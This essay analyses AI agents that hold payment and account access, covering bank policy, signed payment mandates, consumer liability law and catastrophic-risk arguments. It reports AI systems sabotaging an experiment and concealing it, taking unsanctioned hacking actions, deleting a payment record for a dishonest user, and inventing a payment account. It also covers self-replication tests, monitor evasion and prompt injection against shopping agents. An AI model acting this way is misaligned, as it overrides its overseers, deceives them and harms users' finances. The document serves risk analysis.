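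Mills's sources said that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, and one executive said their bank struggled to distinguish an agent with permission from one that had gained access without it. This is plausible because an agent that works through the screen sends the same clicks and password whether or not it has permission.

Despite the blocks, most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills, much as they already do for budgeting programs such as Quicken. JPMorgan told Fortune that it refuses agents that obtain customers' credentials but supports data sharing through open-banking providers. The banks are thus pushing agents away from customers' credentials, which give access with the fewest limits, and towards a route the banks can control. They also have a commercial reason to do this, because an agent that handles a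 customer's finances may send the customer to a competitor.

Banks could let agents do more if agents identified themselves. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, are developing a standard called Poppy, through which a personal agent would identify itself to a company as an agent and show that it has the customer's permission. According to Beliūnas, some of the banks that block agents are helping to design it. But the bank still wouldn't know whether the agent had understood the customer's instructions.

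### What a signed mandate can prove

Payment protocols try to give banks and shops better evidence of what the user wanted. Google announced one of the best known, the Agent Payments Protocol or AP2, in September 2025. It relies on digital signatures. The user's phone holds a private key and uses it to compute a signature from a record. Anyone with the matching public key can then run a check:

Verify(public key, record, signature) = true or false

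If somebody changes a "300" in the record to "900", the signature no longer matches. Only the holder of the private key can make a new signature that matches the changed record.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one office chair by Friday for at most $300. In the version Google announced, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent writes an *intent mandate*, which contains its restatement of the request, the price limit and an expiry time.
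2. The phone displays the mandate. If the user agrees, perhaps with a fingerprint, the phone signs it.
3. The agent finds a shop, and the shop prepares a *cart* that lists the goods, the price and the delivery terms. The shop signs the cart, which commits it to that offer.
4. If the user is present, the user checks and signs the cart as well. If the user is away, the signed intent mandate serves as the evidence of permission.
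5. The card network and the issuer receive a *payment mandate*, which tells them that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The issuer approves or declines the charge.

In a dispute, the bank would have more evidence than a card number and an amount. It could establish that a particular key signed the record before the payment, that nobody has altered the record since, and whether the cart matched it. If an agent made a $900 purchase that the record didn't allow, anyone could find the mismatch. A shop assistant who acted on a customer's phone call would have no comparable record.

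The signature is weaker evidence of what the user meant. The agent wrote the mandate, and a user who clicks through it may sign a limit of $3,000 when they meant $300. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so people may not read mandates closely. The signature also doesn't prove that the phone's owner signed, or that no fraudster persuaded them to.

Passing the checks also doesn't show that the agent chose well. A dishonest shop could plant text that steers the agent to a $299 chair worth $40, and every check would pass. Nor do the checks guarantee delivery, which depends on the shop and the courier.

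A mandate limits spending only if a person or program checks it before the money moves. A program can compare a $900 purchase with a numeric limit, but a person or another model has to interpret a limit written only in words, such as "nothing too expensive". An agent that also has an ordinary card number can pay outside the protocol, without creating a mandate.

### Agents with a real budget

Only a few public trials have let agents manage real money over weeks. The best known is Anthropic's Project Vend, run with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

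The agent's failure had several causes, none of which accounts for most of it. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account it had invented.

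Anthropic's second phase, described in December 2025, used newer models, better tools for checking costs and keeping customer records, and a second agent acting as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. The chief executive contributed little to these improvements, since it granted about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic found it more useful to make the shopkeeper follow a procedure, such as looking up the price and delivery time before it quoted a customer.

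A version of the shop then went to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to manipulate the agent running it. They talked the agent into giving away stock, including a PlayStation it had bought, and used forged company documents to get around the chief executive. The shop lost hundreds of dollars. The agent had improved at running a shop for mostly friendly customers, but this didn't carry over to customers who wanted to cheat it.

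In Anthropic's Project Deal, a trial from December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated with each other on the employees' behalf, with a budget of $100 per person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, people represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got better prices than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice.

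These trials used 2025 models in Anthropic's offices or in a newsroom whose staff were trying to break the system, so they can't be used to estimate how much a 2026 agent would lose for a household. But they do show that spending limits don't prevent every kind of loss. An agent that sells a cube too cheaply or gets a slightly worse price has stayed within its budget and permissions, and the user may never find out.

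### What counts as an unauthorised payment

If an agent exceeds its instructions, an American customer will probably call the bank first. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what customers lose when someone takes money from their account without permission. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's summary, a customer who reports the loss within two days owes at most $50, and one who reports it later but within 60 days owes at most $500. After that there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

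The caps cover only an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer", as defined in Regulation E, the rules under the Act. Under that definition, which Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes in full, someone other than the customer must make the transfer without actual authority, and the customer must receive no benefit from it. An exception removes most cases in which the customer shared access. If the customer gave that person the "access device", the transfer does not count as unauthorised unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission.

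Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, an access device can be a card, a code or any other means that the customer may use to start a transfer, so a password counts. CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who receives access and exceeds their authority. The customer is "fully liable" for those transfers until the bank receives notice.

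These rules were written with people in mind. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and a language model is neither. A bank could make either of two arguments that would leave the customer with the loss. It could argue that the agent is only the customer's tool, so the customer made the transfer, or that the company behind the agent is the person to whom the customer gave access, so the exception applies.

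The customer's best counterargument is probably that a token is not an access device. By definition, an access device must be something the customer can use to start a transfer, and a token issued to Meta, for example, may work only for Meta. If that is right, the exception might not apply, and a company that paid more than the customer allowed might have made an unauthorised transfer. This reading is untested, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect court cases over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

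Credit cards fall under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The cap doesn't cover purchases by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best how this applies to agents. Giving an agent a card number looks a lot like giving it apparent authority.

### The contract with the shop

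The customer may also owe the shop. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that states can adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. That definition fits a shopping agent well, even though the drafters had much simpler programs in mind.

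Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces Ohio's version of the rule on automated transactions, under which two software agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the terms. A customer therefore can't escape a purchase merely because only the agent saw it.

The model law also has a rule for errors. Under the Arizona Legislature's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, an individual can undo an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. This protects a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page, but it doesn't obviously protect one whose own agent made the mistake.

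### An agent pays $900 instead of $300

Suppose the user who wanted one office chair for at most $300 has given the agent a bank login. The agent finds a chair at $300 but misses the note that the shop sells them in sets of three. It pays $900 by electronic transfer from the user's checking account. The user notices that evening and asks the bank for the money back.

A bank employee applying Regulation E might reason as follows.

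- **Did someone else make the transfer?** If the agent is the user's tool, the user made it and the claim ends here. Suppose the bank accepts that the agent's provider made it.
- **Did the provider lack authority?** The user allowed up to $300, so there was no actual authority to pay $900.
- **Did the user receive a benefit?** Three chairs are on their way. The user wanted only one, but the bank can argue that even one chair is a benefit.
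- **Had the user shared the access device?** Yes, the user gave the agent a password, and the bank had received no notice to stop. The exception applies.

The user is then liable for all $900, not just the $600 above the limit. The $50 cap does not apply, even though the user reported the problem within hours.

Calling the bank still matters, though changing the password would be better. If the user says during the call that the agent no longer has permission, and the agent orders another set the next day, the exception doesn't cover the new payment. The user would then have a much stronger claim to the normal cap on that loss.

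The user might instead argue that the transfer was "incorrect." Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to banks about an agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets, points out that banks have to correct incorrect transfers too. But the bank sent exactly the $900 it was ordered to send, and the mistake happened before the order reached it.

The user's best hope is to return the unopened chairs to the shop, which may accept them. If the shop charges $90 for collection, the user loses $90 and an afternoon of their time.

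The outcome changes with the route, even though the agent makes the same mistake each time.

| How the agent paid | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Bank login | The user owes the full $900, less any refund from the shop |
| Ordinary credit card | Probably the user's debt, though the card network may offer a dispute |
| Single-use card with a $300 limit | The issuer declines the charge, and the user loses nothing |
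| AP2 mandate with a $300 limit | The payment fails if someone checks the limit; if nobody does, the user has signed proof of it |
| Crypto wallet holding $1,000 | The money is gone unless the shop returns it |

Even the single-use card needs a limit on total spending across cards. If the agent can get a new card for each purchase and the $300 limit applies to each card separately, it can still spend the same $900 by ordering three chairs one at a time.

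### Wells Fargo's terms and California's examination

Wells Fargo addressed agents in terms that took effect on November 24, 2026. According to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests submitted through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The customer is responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank may block certain tools. Customers accept the terms by continuing to use online banking.

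The new terms extend rules the bank already applied to people. Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a customer who appoints a delegate authorises everything the delegate does, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". The agreement also lets customers limit some users to viewing an account and allow others to make transactions too. A similar choice for agents would protect customers more than a term about who pays.

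*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports similar warnings from other large banks. The effect of such terms is uncertain. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't allow a contract to waive the rights it gives consumers, so if an agent's payment is unauthorised under Regulation E, the bank's terms can't make it authorised. The terms have most effect where the regulation is unclear, though a customer who reads them may also decide not to pursue a valid claim.

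PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on December 8 that California has started to examine whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers. The state has taken a larger role in consumer finance as the federal government has retreated, a change that PYMNTS's *California Moves Into Federal Consumer Protection Void Under Chopra* (2026) connects with Rohit Chopra, a former director of the CFPB.

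Federal banking agencies did not cover AI agents in their 2026 guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to address AI agents, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). For now, a customer's protection when an agent makes a mistake depends on a regulation written before such agents existed, the bank's terms, and what the states choose to enforce.

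### Who should bear the loss

The argument for making the customer pay is that the customer chose the agent, gave it access and can take that access away, while the bank usually sees only the payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If banks had to refund every payment that a customer blamed on an agent, some customers would falsely blame agents for purchases they regretted, and careful customers would help pay for the refunds.

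The argument for making the customer bear the loss is strongest when the customer made an avoidable choice, such as sharing a password when a limited card was available. It is much weaker when the customer set a clear limit and the agent exceeded it, because a customer can't inspect the model or test it on a thousand invoices beforehand.

Banks can absorb losses more easily than households can, and they already run systems that look for unusual payments. They could hold a first payment to an unfamiliar account for a few hours. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 protections with giving people the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments, and payments by agents might need similar protections. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* reports that American Express has started to provide them by extending its purchase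 protection to transactions by agents. However, American Express knows which agents use its system. A bank that had to cover losses from any agent a customer chose would have good reason to block all agents, and most customers who want agents would find that worse than a limited guarantee.

The case for making the agent's provider pay seems to me stronger for mistakes like the one with the chairs. The provider can compare the user's instruction with the agent's actions. It can also correct a fault for every user at once, whereas each customer can learn only from their own loss. At the panel in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

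Under current law, such claims are hard to bring. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many customers would pursue small ones, because legal costs can exceed the loss and providers' terms often require arbitration and rule out group lawsuits. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $90 collection fee. Automatic refunds for payments above a recorded limit would avoid that problem, and a signed mandate would make them easier to administer.

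Provider liability also has gaps. An open-source agent such as OpenClaw may have no company behind it that could pay. A liable provider may refuse to handle payments, or ask for so many confirmations that users stop reading them. If a shop hid the words "set of three" in small print, the provider could reasonably want the shop to pay. The association suggests private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind shops, banks and developers. They could require whoever skipped the $300 check to refund the customer first and argue with the others afterwards.

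## What write access adds to the risk of catastrophe

A wrongly paid invoice can ruin a household's month. A catastrophe, as AI safety researchers use the word, is harm on the scale of mass deaths, a collapsed financial system or a permanent loss of human control. An agent in one inbox is a long way from any of these, and the argument connecting them has several steps:

1. A model pursues a harmful course, because of an aim of its own, a bad misreading of its task or an attacker's instructions.
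2. It has the means to act.
3. Access to computers lets it keep running, copy itself or sabotage other people's work.
4. Access to accounts gives it money, which buys computing power and human labour.
5. Nobody stops it in time, or copies of the same model do the same thing in so many accounts that moderate losses add up.

A catastrophe might not require every step. For example, a model could sabotage research without having any money, or ten million agents could all make the same mistake without any of them intending harm.

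Write access adds to the risk mainly by giving a model the means to act. Without it, a model with a harmful plan has to persuade a person to carry the plan out. Write access probably does little to give a model harmful aims, since a permission doesn't change what the model has learned. There is solid evidence that models sometimes take harmful actions. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the model was trying to complete a hacking exercise, so its actions are weak evidence that it had any lasting aim of its own.

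### Persistence, copying and sabotage

The loop that keeps an agent running is a small program, and an agent with command-line access could schedule the computer to restart it every morning. But the model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can stop the agent by cancelling its API key.

Copying the model is much harder. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, fill very large files that developers guard closely, and access to a user's laptop doesn't help an agent reach them. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal the weights, because anyone can download them. It needs only a powerful enough server and the money to rent it.

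The UK AI Security Institute measured some of these abilities in *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), which divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of them. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Agents have become far more capable since then, so these results are best treated as a minimum. They also measure only what models can do when asked. In the laboratory incidents of 2026, models broke into outside systems to finish a task, not to keep themselves running.

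The evidence of sabotage is better, although it comes from simulations. In one by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment. It noted in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It then found that the training program would load a file from a temporary folder without checking it against the approved version, so it put a file of zeros there, which prevented the planned change. Gemini admitted the substitution only when the project lead asked direct questions before release.

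A text-only model with the same objection could only have argued. Gemini needed write access to only one folder to act on its objection, and without those questions the team would have relied on an experiment that never really took place.

### What money would buy

If a high-end AI chip rents for $3 an hour, an agent that could spend $3,000 unnoticed could keep one running for about six weeks. The agent could also hire people, and a freelancer paid to post a parcel may never learn that the client was an AI.

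*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), mentions an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. In that 2023 test, researchers had to operate the hiring site for the model, GPT-4, but agents can now operate such a site themselves.

An agent could do little with one household's savings unless it could also earn, borrow or steal more. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent lost money in 2025, and although newer models have surely improved, running a shop without a loss is much easier than raising millions of dollars in secret. There is evidence that an agent with a payment method could rent a server or hire someone, but whether it could use such purchases to cause a catastrophe is conjecture.

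### The same failure in ten million accounts

Agents that run on the same model could cause a large loss even if no one planned it. If a faulty update makes each of 10 million agents lose $200, the total is $2 billion. Each customer sees what might be a duplicate bill, and a bank that checks accounts one at a time finds no loss large enough to investigate.

The average loss doesn't capture this danger. Let *N* be the number of accounts, *p* the probability that an account suffers a loss in a given month, and *L* the size of that loss. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two accounts, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The expected total loss is *NpL*, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is

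*σ* = *L* · √(*N* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*])

If each of 10 million accounts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $200 in a given month, the expected total loss is $2 million a month. The standard deviation depends heavily on how correlated the losses are across accounts.

| Correlation between accounts | Standard deviation of the monthly total |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | About $20,000 |
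| 0.01 | About $6.3 million |
| 1 | About $63 million |

If customers' losses are uncorrelated, about 10,000 customers lose $200 each in a typical month, which a bank can budget for. If the losses are perfectly correlated, every customer loses $200 in the same month, once every 1,000 months on average, for a total of $2 billion. Because 1,000 months is 83 years, many years without a loss would be little reassurance.

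There is good evidence that copies of a model behave alike. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed Mythos 5's attack with strong evidence that the target was real, every copy attacked, although the copies did not communicate. They made the same choice because they were the same model in the same situation. Households differ from one another much more than those replays did, which lowers the correlation between copies' behavior, but a bad update or a widely distributed prompt injection could raise it again.

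A $2 billion loss would be a scandal but not a catastrophe, given that Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The harm could be greater if the agents' actions affected the wider financial system. Suppose a false rumour about a bank leads 10 million agents to move $5,000 each to other banks. The bank would lose $50 billion in deposits, perhaps within an hour. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Each transfer could be within its user's limits, and some might even be sensible for that user.

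Financial authorities have warned about a similar problem among professional investors. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, argued in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms trade alike, and that firms depend on a small number of suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee added that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. These are forecasts about banks and funds, given without probabilities, and they are more speculative when applied to household agents.

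### Tools, agents and Scientist AI

One response to these risks is to build AI that can't act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would best achieve a goal, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool shows the user the answer and how it got there. In today's terms, such a tool is a model without write access. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person.

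Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that Karnofsky was describing a planning oracle, a system that answers questions with plans. People may be unable to check a powerful oracle's plans. A driver can see whether a route leads to the airport, but nobody can trace every consequence of a thousand-page plan for an economy, so approving that plan may be little safer than letting the system act.

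Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan has to consider all of its owner's resources, including itself. If the tool is the most capable of these, the best plan may be to let it act. For example, a chatbot asked for the easiest way to keep up with bills may honestly answer that an AI agent should pay them.

In his reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that an AI that acts on its own is worth more than one that waits for approval, so companies that build only tools will fall behind. He also argues that agents will become more intelligent, because they can choose what to study and which experiments to run.

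Gwern's commercial prediction has held up well. In little more than four years, OpenAI went from WebGPT, which was close to read-only, to a general model that operates a computer. His claim about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models first gained much of their ability by predicting existing text, which involves no action, although developers have since added a great deal of trial-and-error training. Even if agents learn better than tools, that is a reason to let models act during training, and it doesn't follow that they need write access to a bank account. A model can practise acting in a sandbox and then work in a household with read access only.

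Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, does not want the most capable AI systems to be agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI" with two components. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both express uncertainty as probabilities and have no goals to achieve in the world.

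One proposed use is as a guard on other AI agents. Before an agent sent $1,800 to an unfamiliar account, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the host program would block the payment if

P(harm | action, evidence) > threshold

Today's automated reviewers do something similar, but they are often the same kind of model as the agent, so they may share its blind spots. A Scientist AI might avoid this, though somebody would still have to define harm and choose the threshold. A user could also turn it into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asked which action would best achieve a goal and then took that action. Bengio published the idea as a research proposal and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

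Mitchell and colleagues (2025) take a more limited position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people give up. The lowest level is a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next, and the highest is a system that writes and runs its own code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people rise as people give up more control, and they oppose building systems at the highest level. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

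This position allows useful agents, but its boundary may be hard to maintain. A coding agent with permission checks turned off can already write and run its own code, and many Claude Code users work that way. A sandbox or a user who happens to be watching often still separates such a session from the top of the scale.

### Anthropic's changing assessment

Karnofsky later co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, which covered Claude Opus 4 (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025). Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes cases in which people deliberately use a model to cause harm. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and has updated its assessment several times since.

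| Date | Main models | Anthropic's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

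In April, Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think they posed significant risks at that level of capability but said more capable models would require more rigour. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) attributes the move to "low" in August to the summer's cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic confirmed in September that the incidents had made it less certain.

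These ratings are hard to interpret because they don't correspond to specific probabilities. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the pathways to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. The change from "very low" to "low" could therefore mean a small increase or a large one.

The first rating relied on Opus 4 being unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes, poor at hiding what it was doing and unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals, and on Anthropic having some monitoring in place. The company warned that the risk could increase substantially if any of these protections weakened. Agents have since become much more reliable on long tasks, so the safety case now depends more on models being unable or unwilling to hide harmful behaviour.

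Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August makes this dependence explicit. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarises how the company then breaks down the remaining risk. It considers known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each of them,

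risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Write access can increase the last two factors even if the model stays the same. An agent with more permissions can do more damage, and it can finish before anyone reacts.

Anthropic argues, in part, that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe and that monitoring would catch at least one. If each of ten attempts independently had a 20% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be about 89%. But the attempts may not be independent, because a monitor that misses one method may miss it every time. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search old records. Those break-ins occurred in tests rather than everyday work inside the company, but the late discovery is a fair reason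 to doubt that monitoring would catch an attempt in time.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm, while most of what went wrong in the OpenAI incident was a side effect of what the models were trying to do. He still agrees that "low" is a reasonable overall rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but they worked only from the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

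The August report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including weakening safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, escaping from the developer's control and influencing decisions in major governments. None starts with a household account. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. This makes sense, because letting an agent edit the code used to train its successors is more dangerous than letting it spend $912. According to Axios, Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data.

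The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, reached a broadly similar conclusion in February. It found that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warned that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. The laboratory incidents that summer showed that models would cross boundaries on live systems, but not that they could resist a determined effort to stop them.

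### How much a household account adds

People can follow a model's advice even if it has no write access, and for some catastrophes advice could be enough. Someone trying to build a weapon needs instructions more than they need an agent that can pay bills. An agent may also do things that its user could easily have done alone. In another run of Lynch and colleagues' simulation with the dishonest founder, GPT-5.5 removed the record of a $35,000 payment to him, which he could have done himself in minutes.

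Write access adds more risk when the harm depends on the speed or number of actions. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million people the same bad tip, which costs $200 to follow, and 3% of them act on it on the first day. They lose $60 million, and everyone else still has time to hear a correction. If 10 million agents act on the tip immediately, the loss is $2 billion before anyone can publish a correction. People who read the same advice differ in how quickly they act and how much they trust it, which protects them as a group.

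A model with a catastrophic aim would gain little from one household's computer and savings. To use those of millions of households, its copies would have to share that aim, hide it from users and the developer, and act together. The evidence falls far short of showing that copies do all this. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its sabotage in a simulation, but that doesn't show a lasting goal or coordination between copies. A shared fault could cause losses across many accounts without either, so the evidence supports accidental losses much better than a coordinated takeover.

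Identity checks and transaction limits only partly constrain agents. The models tested in *RepliBench* had difficulty with identity checks, which would make it harder for an escaped agent to open its own accounts. But an agent working in a customer's account doesn't have to pass these checks, because the customer already has. A daily limit of $500 per account would also allow all of the 10 million payments of $200. To catch those, a bank or payment network has to monitor the total across customers.

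Millions of agents that rely on one provider can fail together, but the provider could also stop them all by cancelling their credentials at once. This makes a shared fault easier to stop than one spread across thousands of unrelated programs, provided somebody notices it quickly. A shutdown becomes harder to use as households come to rely on agents for essential payments, because stopping 10 million agents on the last day of the month may also stop 10 million rent payments.
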